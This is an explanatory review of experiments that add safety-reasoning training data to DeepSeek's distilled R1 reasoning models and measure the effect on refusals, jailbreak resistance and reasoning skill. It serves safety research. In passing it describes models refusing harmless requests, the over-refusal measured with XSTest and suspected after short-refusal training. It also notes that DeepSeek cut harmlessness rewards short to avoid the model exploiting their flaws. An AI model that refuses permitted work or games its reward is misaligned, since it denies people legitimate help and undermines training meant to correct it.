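# Adding safety-reasoning data to distilled open reasoning models: what controlled experiments show

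## Distilled reasoning models, the safety gap between developers, and how the experiments work

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released one called R1, along with six much smaller models that had learned to reason by training on a larger model's outputs. This method is called distillation, and the larger model is called the teacher and the smaller one the student. The small models, called R1-Distill, did well at mathematics and programming, and anyone could download and modify them. They also answered many harmful requests that other developers' models refuse.

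Over the following year, several academic groups tried to make the released models safer cheaply by training them further on examples in which the written reasoning considers whether a request is harmful before answering or refusing. The training sets ranged from about a thousand examples to forty thousand. Each group then measured how much safer the model had become and what had gotten worse.

Open models from different developers vary widely in how often they comply with harmful requests, and outsiders rarely know why. The developer of a safer model may have spent years on safety research, or may only have included a small set of refusals in its training data that a competitor left out. If adding a small dataset makes a less safe model refuse harmful requests about as often as a safer one, the second explanation becomes more plausible.

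### How DeepSeek made the R1-Distill models

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with example responses. The model predicts each example response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and training adjusts its parameters to make the example's actual next token more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

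DeepSeek used both SFT and RL to train R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that starts with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, followed by an RL stage that mainly rewards correct answers. A large round of SFT follows, then a second RL stage that adds rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness score comes from a separate model, which DeepSeek trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. This model scores both the reasoning trace (the text before the answer) and the answer itself. DeepSeek used the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer risked teaching the model to exploit their flaws.

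The student models got almost none of this. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, each for two or three passes over the same set of about 800,000 examples it had used for R1's own large SFT round. It did not add an RL stage. Guo and colleagues write that an RL stage could have improved the models substantially, and they leave that work to other researchers.

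| Distilled model | Starting model | Kind of starting model |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | base |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | base |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | base |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | base |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | base |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Instruct |

The right-hand column matters for safety because it shows which model each student started from. A base model has only been pretrained, while an Instruct model is one its developer then trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Five of the six students started from base models, so anything they had learned about refusing came from pretraining or from DeepSeek's 800,000 examples.

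Distillation transferred reasoning skill very well. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 55.5% of the problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), while OpenAI's GPT-4o, a far more expensive model without long reasoning, solved 9.3%. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly by RL for more than 10,000 steps. It solved 47.0%, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. Since imitating good text was enough to transfer this skill, it is reasonable to hope that imitating text that shows careful reasoning about harm would transfer that kind of reasoning too.

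### What DeepSeek disclosed about safety in the data

Guo and colleagues break the training set down by subject. It holds 395,285 mathematics examples, 211,129 on code, 10,124 on science, 10,395 on logic and 177,812 labelled "general". Mathematics and code make up three quarters of the set, and no category covers safety. Any refusals are presumably among the general examples, which include creative writing, open-ended questions and role-play. DeepSeek built that portion partly by reusing fine-tuning data from DeepSeek-V3, its earlier chat model. V3 refuses some requests, so the reused data probably includes a few refusals, but the paper gives no count. The filters it describes for the reasoning examples removed wrong answers and unreadable text.

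The descriptions of the teacher model are also inconsistent. According to the passage on distillation, the 800,000 samples came from R1. According to the more detailed passage on how DeepSeek built the dataset, the reasoning traces came from a checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) at the end of the first RL stage. The second account must be right for the reasoning examples, because R1 itself was trained on them. So for about 600,000 of the examples, the students imitated a model that had not yet received any reward for harmlessness.

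No one outside DeepSeek can settle the matter by counting examples in the fine-tuning data, because the sentence in *DeepSeek-R1* that announces the data's release has "xxx" where the link should be.

The same paper's long safety report covers R1 but has no results for the distilled models. On 1,120 in-house questions in Chinese and English, R1 without DeepSeek's external filter gave unsafe responses 25.2% of the time, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.8% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. When DeepSeek combined the questions with jailbreak prompts, which reword or frame a harmful request to get past a model's refusals, R1's rate rose to 85.9% and the Qwen model's to 29.7%. In DeepSeek's own tests, even the finished R1, which had harmlessness training, gave unsafe responses much more often than another developer's open model.

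### How large the gap between developers is

In January 2026, a group at Huawei published a broader comparison, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026). They tested 32 open models from thirteen families, with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters and release dates between September 2023 and December 2025. They drew about 22,000 prompts from five public test sets and ran them under several attack settings. A judge model labeled each response safe or unsafe nine times, and the majority label counted. A response passed only if both the reasoning trace and the answer were safe. The result is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe response, so lower is better.

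The ranking averages each model's worst result over the attack settings on each of the five test sets. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3 were the safest families. The three most vulnerable were R1-Distill, Mistral-v0.3 and ByteDance's Seed-OSS. In most families, larger models were somewhat easier to attack, so size does not explain the order. openPangu, a model from the researchers' employer, Huawei, did worse than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was more than a year older.

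Li and colleagues suggest that the differences between model families may reflect how much each institution has invested in safety research. This is a guess about causes that their data cannot test. They concede that the families' safety data and training methods are not directly comparable.

Because the Huawei ranking uses each model's worst result, it shows that developers differ in how well their models withstand attacks, but it doesn't directly measure how the models differ when no attack is used. Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, for example, had an attack success rate of 0.6% in one comparison without any attack and 96.5% under the most damaging setting. A model near the bottom of the ranking may therefore refuse nearly every harmful request that a user simply types in.

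The group also compared five distilled models with the models they came from. One of the five is a later release from May 2025, which DeepSeek built on Qwen3-8B. The group concluded that the distilled versions were consistently less safe than their originals, but the detailed results are more mixed. Under one attack setting, the attack success rate on the test set AdvBench was 7.9% for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and 58.6% for R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Under the same kind of attack, distillation gave some protection to Qwen3-8B and to the base model Qwen2.5-32B, and it made little difference to the safety of two other Qwen models. This is roughly what one would expect if distillation erodes whatever refusal training a model already had. The Llama figures are not a true before-and-after comparison, because DeepSeek lists Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, not Llama 3.1, as the starting point.

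An earlier paper, *SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), had made the right comparison, between R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. GPT-4o judged which model's response was safer in 350 pairs, and the Instruct model won 45.7% of them to the distilled model's 32.3%. An automatic safety check had already flagged all 350 cases, so they are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size. GPT-4o also compared the distilled model with the plain base model, Llama-3.1-70B, and judged the distilled model's response safer for 76.6% of queries, so some of Meta's refusal training had apparently survived.

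*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) has the cleanest comparison for ordinary requests. It reports scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same four test sets. Meta trained the first model and DeepSeek the second, both from the base model Llama-3.1-8B, so pretraining cannot account for the difference in their scores. The scores are safety rates, meaning the share of responses that a judge model labels safe.

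| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Meta) | R1-Distill-Llama-8B (DeepSeek) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 99.0% | 59.1% | 39.9 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 96.0% | 42.0% | 54.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| WildChat | 71.6% | 68.4% | 3.2 |

Meta's model does not produce long reasoning traces, so this is not quite a comparison of two reasoning models. It still shows that a developer's training after pretraining can change the safety rate by tens of points. The size of the gap depends on the test, ranging from very large on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 100 disallowed requests, to almost zero on WildChat.

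### The common experiment

The idea of training a model to reason about safety rules comes from OpenAI, where Guan and colleagues published *Deliberative Alignment* in December 2024. Their method trains a model to think through the relevant safety policies in its reasoning trace before it responds. Earlier safety datasets mostly paired a harmful request with a short refusal and contained no reasoning. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's method combines SFT with RL and relies on proprietary data, and other groups had no published policies or examples to work from. In the academic experiments, researchers also train models to reason about harm before answering, but they usually use only SFT. They write their own data or generate it with open models.

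Most of these experiments follow the same plan. A group picks a student, usually one or more of the R1-Distill models, and runs SFT on a safety dataset. It then tests the original and fine-tuned versions with the same prompts, sampling settings and judge. Jiang and colleagues used R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Wang and colleagues used five students from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Both groups used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, to keep random sampling from affecting the comparison.

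Because only the fine-tuning changed, any difference in scores is an effect of the fine-tuning. Finding out which property of the data produced that effect requires a second dataset that differs only in that property. Jiang and colleagues made one by keeping the requests identical and replacing the long reasoning responses with ordinary ones from GPT-3.5. Determining how far such results apply to what a developer did in its own training is a separate and harder problem.

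The groups measure harmful requests first, and three test sets recur:

- StrongREJECT is a set of a little over 300 requests that violate typical usage policies, stated plainly. Li and colleagues used a much larger version, with 11,573 prompts that wrap such requests in jailbreaks.
- WildJailbreak consists of jailbreak prompts that language models wrote using tactics found in real conversations. Both Jiang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues test on 250 of them.
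- WildChat is a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, from which Wang and colleagues took 370 prompts to see whether a model refuses disallowed content.

A model that refused every request would have a 100% safety rate, so experiments also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The usual test, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts, such as questions about how to kill a running computer program, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

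Finally, the experiments measure the models' mathematics and programming skills, which are the main reason to use them. Typical tests are MATH-500 and AIME for mathematics and HumanEval or LiveCodeBench for programming. Some of these tests are very small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 percentage points, and a change of that size after safety training is little evidence that the model's ability changed.

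Nearly all the safety figures depend on a judge model, most often Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta. To test it, Jiang and colleagues labelled 360 responses from six reasoning models by hand, then dropped the 88 they were unsure about. Llama Guard agreed with the human label on 88.2% of the remaining 272, compared with 80.9% for the judge from the HarmBench benchmark and 70.2% for a simple search for refusal phrases. Wang and colleagues chose Llama Guard because of this result. An error rate of about one in eight, measured only on the clear cases, is tolerable when a model's score moves by 40 points but a serious problem when two datasets differ by three or four.

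Judges also differ in what they count as unsafe. Li and colleagues used Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, and counted a response as unsafe if its reasoning trace was unsafe, even if the model went on to refuse. For Qwen3-32B on the test set SorryBench, 13.3% of answers were unsafe when judged alone, compared with 21.9% of whole responses. Li and colleagues noticed that Qwen3Guard sometimes flags a trace just because the model discusses the harmful request before refusing it. Safety data teach a model to write such traces, so this judge can make a repaired model look less safe than it is.

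### The share of the gap closed

A gain of 30 points means one thing if the stronger model is 35 points ahead and another if it is 80 ahead. To put gains on the scale of the difference between developers, divide one by the other:

share of the gap closed = (weaker model after safety data − weaker model before) ÷ (stronger model − weaker model before)

All three scores must come from the same benchmark. This is this reference's own arithmetic, and the papers do not report it.

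In a made-up example, a distilled model has a safety rate of 40% and a comparable model from another developer has 90%. If SFT on a safety dataset raises the distilled model to 70%, it gains 30 points of a 50-point gap, so the share of the gap closed is 60%. If it reached 95% instead, the share would be 110%, meaning the distilled model had overtaken the other one. A negative share means that training made the model less safe. Using attack success rates instead of safety rates gives the same share, because the gain and the gap both change sign.

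The share of the gap closed depends on which model represents the stronger developer. If the reference model scores 75% instead of 90%, the same 30-point gain closes 86% of the gap. The share is also unreliable when the gap is small. On WildChat, the two Llama descendants in the table above differ by 3.2 points, or about 12 of 370 prompts, so a few judging errors could double the share or reduce it to zero.

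Mixing scores from different papers is even riskier. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B before any safety training, Jiang and colleagues report a StrongREJECT safety rate of 46.6% and Wang and colleagues report 59.1%, although both used greedy decoding and a version of Llama Guard. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the two groups' scores are within half a point of each other. The cause of the Llama discrepancy is unclear, but a different version of Llama Guard or a different prompt format might be enough to explain it. This 12.5-point difference is close to a third of the 39.9-point gap on that test, so the before, after and reference scores should all come from the same research group.

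## SafeChain: 40,000 filtered traces and a modest gain

Before building their dataset, Jiang and colleagues measured the safety of twelve reasoning models in February 2025. They used StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, with Llama Guard as the judge. Seven were R1 and the six models distilled from it. The others came from Alibaba, Google, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Skywork, and NovaSky, a group at Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab.

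### Three reasoning models with the same pretraining

Three of the twelve models are built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. They have the same size and pretraining, so the differences in their safety rates must come from later training.

| Model | Developer | Version of Qwen2.5-32B it started from | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | Instruct | 97.1% | 64.0% |
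| Sky-T1-32B-Flash | NovaSky | Instruct | 51.4% | 50.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek | base | 50.5% | 57.2% |

Starting from an Instruct model is evidently not enough to keep a reasoning model safe. Sky-T1 started from the same Instruct model as QwQ but scored 45.7 points lower on StrongREJECT. The DeepSeek model's low score may therefore not be due only to starting from a base model, which has had no refusal training.

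NovaSky trained its models cheaply and for purposes other than safety. It advertised a recipe costing less than $450 in the title of *Sky-T1* (2025), its announcement of the original model. It then made the Flash version by preference training, in which a model learns to favor one of two responses to the same question. In *Think Less, Achieve More*, Griggs, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe using about 10,000 pairs of mathematics and programming solutions, chosen to shorten the model's reasoning, and mention no safety data. Jiang and colleagues do not describe how Alibaba trained QwQ, so it is unclear whether Alibaba added safety data or found a way to teach reasoning without eroding existing refusals.

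The gap also varies by subject. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave unsafe responses to 74% of StrongREJECT's requests about violence and 71% of those about non-violent crimes, but to only 8% of the requests for hateful or harassing material. QwQ's rates were 7%, 0% and 2%. The paper's commentary describes these numbers as safety scores, which reverses the ranking of subjects, but they match the models' overall results only if they are unsafe rates. DeepSeek's model therefore refused requests for hateful or harassing material quite reliably, even though it started from a base model.

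On jailbreak prompts, QwQ's lead over R1-Distill-Qwen-32B shrinks from 46.6 points to 6.8, or 17 of 250 prompts. Whatever made QwQ safe works mainly on plainly stated requests. Better results on WildJailbreak are possible. In the July 2025 version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues added Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a safety rate of 99.2% on a 50-prompt subset. They caution that external filters may inflate the scores of models they could reach only through a company's servers.

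R1 had a safety rate of 84.7% on StrongREJECT, while its students ranged from 19.2% for the smallest to 55.3% for the largest. This gap fits DeepSeek's more detailed account of its data, in which the students' reasoning examples came from a checkpoint that had not yet had harmlessness training. Size may also contribute, since R1 has nearly ten times as many parameters as its largest student. On WildJailbreak, though, the largest student was slightly safer than R1, at 67.2% against 62.8%.

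Small differences in this survey should be given little weight because scores can change substantially with the test conditions. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored 42.8% on the full StrongREJECT set with greedy decoding and 58.0% on a 60-request subset with random sampling. QwQ scored about 97% under both conditions, so its lead on plain requests is reliable.

### Building the dataset

For the survey, Jiang and colleagues had Llama Guard judge the reasoning traces and answers of R1 and its students separately. On StrongREJECT, 42.8% of responses had a safe trace, and nearly all of those also had a safe answer. When the trace was unsafe, the answer was also unsafe about three times in five. A model that learned to write safer traces might therefore give safer answers, although the correlation alone doesn't establish that.

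The requests in SafeChain come from the training portion of WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 prompts with responses. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced the dataset, describes four types of prompt. GPT-4 wrote plain harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about killing bacteria in raw sushi. Language models then rewrote both kinds as jailbreak prompts, combining two to seven tactics from real conversations, so some prompts look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful.

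Including harmless prompts in the training data helps keep the model from refusing harmless requests. In an experiment in the same paper, a Llama 2 model trained on only the harmful half of the data refused 54.4% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, compared with 1.6% when it was trained on all four types.

Jiang and colleagues sampled 12,500 prompts of each type, 50,000 in all. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the largest of DeepSeek's students, now served as the teacher and wrote five responses to each prompt. Llama Guard checked them, and the group kept a prompt only if all five responses were safe. They then picked one of the five at random. The final dataset has 40,000 examples:

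| Type of prompt | Sampled | In SafeChain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmless | 12,500 | 11,056 |
| Plain, harmful | 12,500 | 8,591 |
| Jailbreak style, harmless | 12,500 | 11,056 |
| Jailbreak style, harmful | 12,500 | 9,297 |

More than half of SafeChain's examples (22,112) are harmless requests. The responses average 1,049 tokens, and generating all of them cost about $200. In the paper's sample output from a model trained on this data, the user asks for recipes for an incendiary weapon. The reasoning trace mentions the danger and the law, includes the possibility that the person may only be curious, and ends with a plan to refuse and suggest safe chemistry experiments.

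The weakness of this procedure is that the filter removes most of the requests on which the teacher is unreliable, so the student is never trained on a good response to them. If the teacher responds safely to a request with probability p, and the five responses are independent, the request passes the filter with probability p⁵. A request that the teacher handles safely 95% of the time has a 77% chance of entering the dataset. At 80% the chance is 33%, and at 50% it is 3%.

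Jiang and colleagues sampled five responses from the teacher, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, to each of 60 StrongREJECT requests. All five were safe for only a third of the requests, so the same filter would have discarded the other two thirds.

Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2025) argue in *UnsafeChain* that SafeChain mainly trains models to respond safely to requests that already get safe responses, and that weaker models also need examples of the hard cases. This objection is somewhat overstated, because requests that are easy for a 70-billion-parameter teacher can be hard for a 7-billion-parameter student. The student can still learn something from SafeChain, but the dataset has no examples that would make it safer than its teacher where the teacher is weak.

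Tomar and colleagues tested their idea by building a dataset of 13,604 examples. They collected prompts to which R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave unsafe responses, had GPT-4.1 rewrite those responses, and added mathematics, programming and factual questions. Training on this dataset raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's safety rate on StrongREJECT from 32.0% to 58.0%, while the version they trained on SafeChain fell to 26.5%. However, their dataset included other requests from StrongREJECT. On JBB-Behaviors, which was not in the training data, the 7B model scored 52.3% with their dataset and 54.3% with SafeChain, and the 8B model scored 59.7% with their dataset and 59.0% with SafeChain. The advantage of hard cases therefore mostly disappears on unfamiliar requests, and the switch to GPT-4.1 could explain some of the remaining advantage.

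### SafeChain compared with ordinary answers

Jiang and colleagues' comparison dataset, WJ-40K, contains GPT-3.5's ordinary responses to the same requests. These responses average 250 tokens and contain no reasoning traces. The group fine-tuned its 7B Qwen and 8B Llama students on each dataset.

| Test | 7B before | 7B + SafeChain | 7B + WJ-40K | 8B before | 8B + SafeChain | 8B + WJ-40K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
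| StrongREJECT, safety rate | 36.4% | 53.4% | 95.2% | 46.6% | 62.3% | 98.1% |
| WildJailbreak, safety rate | 49.6% | 61.2% | 96.8% | 48.8% | 62.8% | 97.2% |
| XSTest, refusals of harmless requests | 3.2% | 4.4% | 8.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 81.0% | 79.5% | 75.7% | 74.1% | 74.1% | 69.7% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 83.6% | 79.4% | 86.6% | 83.2% | 70.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 43.3% | 16.7% |
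| HumanEval, programming | 39.0% | 63.4% | 62.2% | 45.1% | 54.9% | 51.2% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 39.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 40.4% | 40.5% | 17.4% |

Training on SafeChain raised the StrongREJECT safety rate by 17.0 points for the 7B model and 15.7 for the 8B model, but both still gave unsafe responses to more than a third of the test requests. Training on ordinary answers to the same training requests raised it by 58.8 and 51.5 points. This made both models about as safe as QwQ on this test, so supervised data alone can evidently produce that level of safety on plain harmful requests.

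Training on WJ-40K weakened reasoning, cutting LiveCodeBench scores by more than half and the 8B model's MATH-500 score by 16.6 points. LiveCodeBench scores did not change with SafeChain. Over-refusal increased only slightly even with WJ-40K, after which the 7B model refused 21 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, up from 8.

Some of the other changes are hard to interpret. HumanEval scores for the 7B model rose by more than 20 points with either dataset, though neither was designed to teach programming. Jiang and colleagues suggest that SafeChain's traces may improve reasoning because they resemble the models' original training data. That can't explain why WJ-40K, which has no traces, helped nearly as much. The original models may have been failing HumanEval because of formatting or repetition, which almost any fine-tuning might fix. The 8B model's improvement on AIME, from 5 problems to 13,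 is weak evidence of better reasoning, because the 7B model solved two fewer problems than before.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's answers were so much more effective because OpenAI strictly moderated the model. The way *WildTeaming at Scale* built its data may also have helped. For each harmful jailbreak prompt, the dataset reuses the refusal that GPT-3.5 wrote for the plain version of the request. If WJ-40K kept those responses, a student model would have seen thousands of disguised requests, each followed immediately by a refusal of the underlying request. SafeChain's teacher had to respond to the disguised prompt itself, and Llama Guard could label a vague but compliant response as safe.

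The missing traces may also have contributed. Training on 40,000 responses without reasoning could teach a model to reason less or not at all. In the group's other tests, forcing R1-Distill models to skip the trace made them much safer without any training. Jiang and colleagues do not report how long the models' traces were after training on WJ-40K. WJ-40K also differs from SafeChain in the writer and length of its responses, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

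The WildJailbreak scores also overstate the benefit of both datasets, because the test prompts come from the same process as the training prompts. When *WildTeaming at Scale* added 200,000 WildJailbreak examples to a Llama 2 model's training data, the attack success rate fell from 71.0% to 1.7% on WildJailbreak's own test prompts. On an independent collection of human-written jailbreaks, it fell from 66.0% to 14.0%, which is still a big improvement but leaves many more failures. StrongREJECT is the fairer test here because it is not the source of SafeChain's requests.

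The survey also provides reference scores for measuring how much of the safety gap SafeChain closed. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, which started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 66.1% on StrongREJECT. SafeChain closed about 80% of the gap between R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Skywork's model, but Skywork's model was not especially safe. When the reference is QwQ, which is about four times larger, SafeChain closed 31% of the gap for the 8B model and 28% for the 7B model. WJ-40K closed 102% and 97% of those same gaps.

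A side experiment makes SafeChain's gain look fragile. To save money, Jiang and colleagues had R1-Distill-Qwen-7B write safe responses for a random 20% of the requests, then trained the same model on the mixed dataset. Its StrongREJECT safety rate was 43.8%, a gain of 7.4 points instead of 17.0. With 25% of the responses from the small model, the gain was 5.5 points. More than half of the improvement was lost in both cases, although the group presents this as a cheaper way to keep it. Either the quality of the traces matters a lot, even when every response is nominally safe, or results vary considerably between training runs. The paper reports no repeated runs that would separate the two explanations.

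### Attempts to reproduce the result

Other groups have had trouble matching SafeChain's results. Tomar and colleagues repeated the experiment with LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small number of added parameters. On StrongREJECT, the 8B model improved from 31.6% to 42.5%, but the 7B model fell from 31.9% to 26.5%. On WildJailbreak, the two models gained 3.2 and 1.6 points.

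They list several possible causes, including their limit of 1,024 tokens, where Jiang and colleagues had allowed 8,192. The median SafeChain response has 1,045 tokens, so if the limit applied to the training examples, it cut off more than half of them and would often have removed the final refusal. The limit would not explain everything, since the two models were trained on the same data, yet the 7B model's GSM8K score fell from 78.6% to 28.3% while the 8B model's barely changed.

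*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) also reports a retest of SafeChain using LoRA on three R1-Distill models and a fourth reasoning model. SafeChain improved safety more consistently than a competing method, but the models still gave harmful responses to roughly 10% of requests in most tests. Their math accuracy dropped by about 20%, even though the training data included mathematical reasoning examples. This contradicts Jiang and colleagues' finding that SafeChain leaves reasoning intact, at least for LoRA training.

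### *Safety Tax*: 1,000 traces or 1,000 short refusals

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety training leaves reasoning ability unharmed. The main model they trained was s1.1-32B, a reasoning model other researchers had made by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen Instruct model on reasoning examples. They compared two sets of 1,000 training examples. One was a sample of SafeChain's plain harmful requests with their long traces. In the other, called DirectRefusal, every trace was the sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a short refusal.

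SafeChain measured safety with 1,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails, a safety dataset that comes with its own judge model. It tested reasoning with AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Qwen Instruct model | s1.1-32B | s1.1-32B + SafeChain sample | s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, attack success rate | 16.7% | 60.4% | 30.8% | 0.8% |
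| AIME 2024, accuracy | 16.7% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 13.3% |
| GPQA, accuracy | 40.4% | 58.6% | 51.5% | 35.4% |
| MATH-500, accuracy | 65.2% | 91.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |
| Average accuracy | 40.8% | 63.4% | 56.3% | 32.5% |

Reasoning training had raised the attack success rate by 43.7 points, in line with the Sky-T1 result. The SafeChain sample reversed about two thirds of that increase and lowered average accuracy by 7.1 points. Training on the short refusals made the model far safer than the Instruct model it came from, but also worse at reasoning. Huang and colleagues call this loss of reasoning ability the safety tax and conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

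That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Both training sets contained only harmful requests, without the harmless examples that make up more than half of the full SafeChain. Huang and colleagues also trained for five passes over the data instead of two, and their learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, was five times that of Jiang and colleagues. A model trained repeatedly on traces that all contain the same sentence may well learn to stop reasoning about anything. Huang and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, so the model with an attack success rate of 0.8% could also be refusing many harmless requests.

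The safety scores also have problems. DirectRefusal's requests and the test questions both came from the BeaverTails family, which gave DirectRefusal an advantage over SafeChain. Some of the test's supposedly harmful requests are also mild. Huang and colleagues print one example, a request for a Spanish swear word. The model trained on SafeChain still tried to answer it, and the judge counted the response as harmful.

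SafeChain's results look weaker on two other student models. On R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the SafeChain sample reduced the attack success rate only from 50.7% to 42.1%, while DirectRefusal's short refusals brought it down to 6.3%. The GPQA score fell by 1.0 point with SafeChain and 15.2 points with DirectRefusal. Huang and colleagues suspect that SafeChain did less damage here because another R1-Distill model had written its traces, so they resembled what the student already produced. That resemblance might also explain why the student learned so little from them. On LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8.1 points without improving safety, as the attack success rate went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

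## STAR-1: 1,000 policy-based examples

STAR-1 has one-fortieth as many examples as SafeChain, yet it made the same R1-Distill models much safer. Wang and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Santa Cruz, combined two existing ideas. One came from studies of mathematical reasoning, in which models learned a great deal from about a thousand well-chosen examples. The LIMO model that Huang and colleagues tested, for instance, learned from 817. The other, reasoning from written safety policies, came from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment*.

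### From half a million requests to 1,000

Wang and colleagues began with 529,816 requests from 18 existing safety datasets. People wrote some, language models wrote others, and templates produced the rest. The group describes all the requests as harmful, but the count includes all of WildJailbreak, which also has harmless prompts. WildJailbreak and BeaverTails together supplied 84% of the total.

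Most of these requests were near-copies of each other. The group removed requests that shared long runs of words, used very similar vocabulary or meant nearly the same thing. It ran the same three checks against the test sets, so that no student would train on a question very close to one in its test. This left 40,961 requests.

Wang and colleagues then defined eight categories of harm: harassment and hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, crime, misinformation, privacy, and intellectual property. They wrote a short policy for each, drawing on the published usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each policy has an objective and a few rules for responding. Under the crime policy, for example, a model must refuse to explain how to hack into a system but may give a historical account of how famous hackers worked. The self-harm policy combines refusal with a compassionate message and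 helplines.

GPT-4o assigned each request to one or more categories, and the group set aside any that fitted none. R1, the teacher, then received each remaining request with the matching policies. The group prompted R1 to treat the policies as its own memory, cite the relevant rules in its reasoning trace, and decide whether to refuse, give a safe partial answer or comply. The training examples contain only the request, the trace and the answer, so the student has to learn to produce the relevant rule without seeing the policy.

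In one example, a user who wants to threaten witnesses asks where they live or work. In its trace, R1 identifies the harassment policy, cites the policy's first section as requiring refusal, and raises the option of offering other information but rejects it. It then refuses in three sentences. STAR-1's examples average 359 tokens, about a third of SafeChain's 1,052, according to *R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025).

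GPT-4o scored each trace and answer from 0 to 10 on three qualities: whether the content was safe and helpful, whether R1 had applied only the relevant rules, and whether the reasoning was logical and consistent with the answer. The group kept only the 2,368 examples, about one in seventeen, that scored 10 on all three.

To cut these to 1,000 without letting a few sources or categories dominate, the group calculated a discard value for each example x:

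source share p_s(x) = examples from x's source ÷ all remaining examples

category share p_c(x) = examples in x's category ÷ all remaining examples

P_discard(x) = p_s(x) × p_c(x) if both shares are at least average, and 0 otherwise

In a hypothetical pool where 30% of the examples come from one source and 25% belong to one category, an example with both has a discard value of 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. An example from the same source but in a rare category has a value of zero, which protects it from removal. Wang and colleagues repeatedly removed the example with the highest value until 1,000 remained. They call the value a probability but use it only to rank examples, without any random draw. The final set is more balanced than the original pool but still uneven, because some categories had few examples with perfect scores.

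Wang and colleagues released the final 1,000 examples, the larger set of about 41,000 and the five models they trained, which made it easy for other groups to test the data.

### Results for five distilled models

The students trained for five passes over the data, a total of 40 parameter updates, which took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards for the 8B model. The table gives each model's average safety rate on StrongREJECT, JBB-Behaviors, WildChat and WildJailbreak. The reasoning score is the average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge. The share of the gap closed is measured against the Instruct model of the same size.

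| Student | Safety before | Safety after STAR-1 | Matching Instruct model's safety | Share of the gap closed | Reasoning before | Reasoning after STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 81.6% | 119% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 80.7% | 136% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 85.0% | 133% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | 86.5% | 141% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
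| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | 88.0% | 141% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

The average safety gain is 40.0 points. All five students scored higher than the matching Instruct model, so every share exceeds 100%. For the 32B model, the share is (96.1 − 68.4) ÷ (88.0 − 68.4) = 141%.

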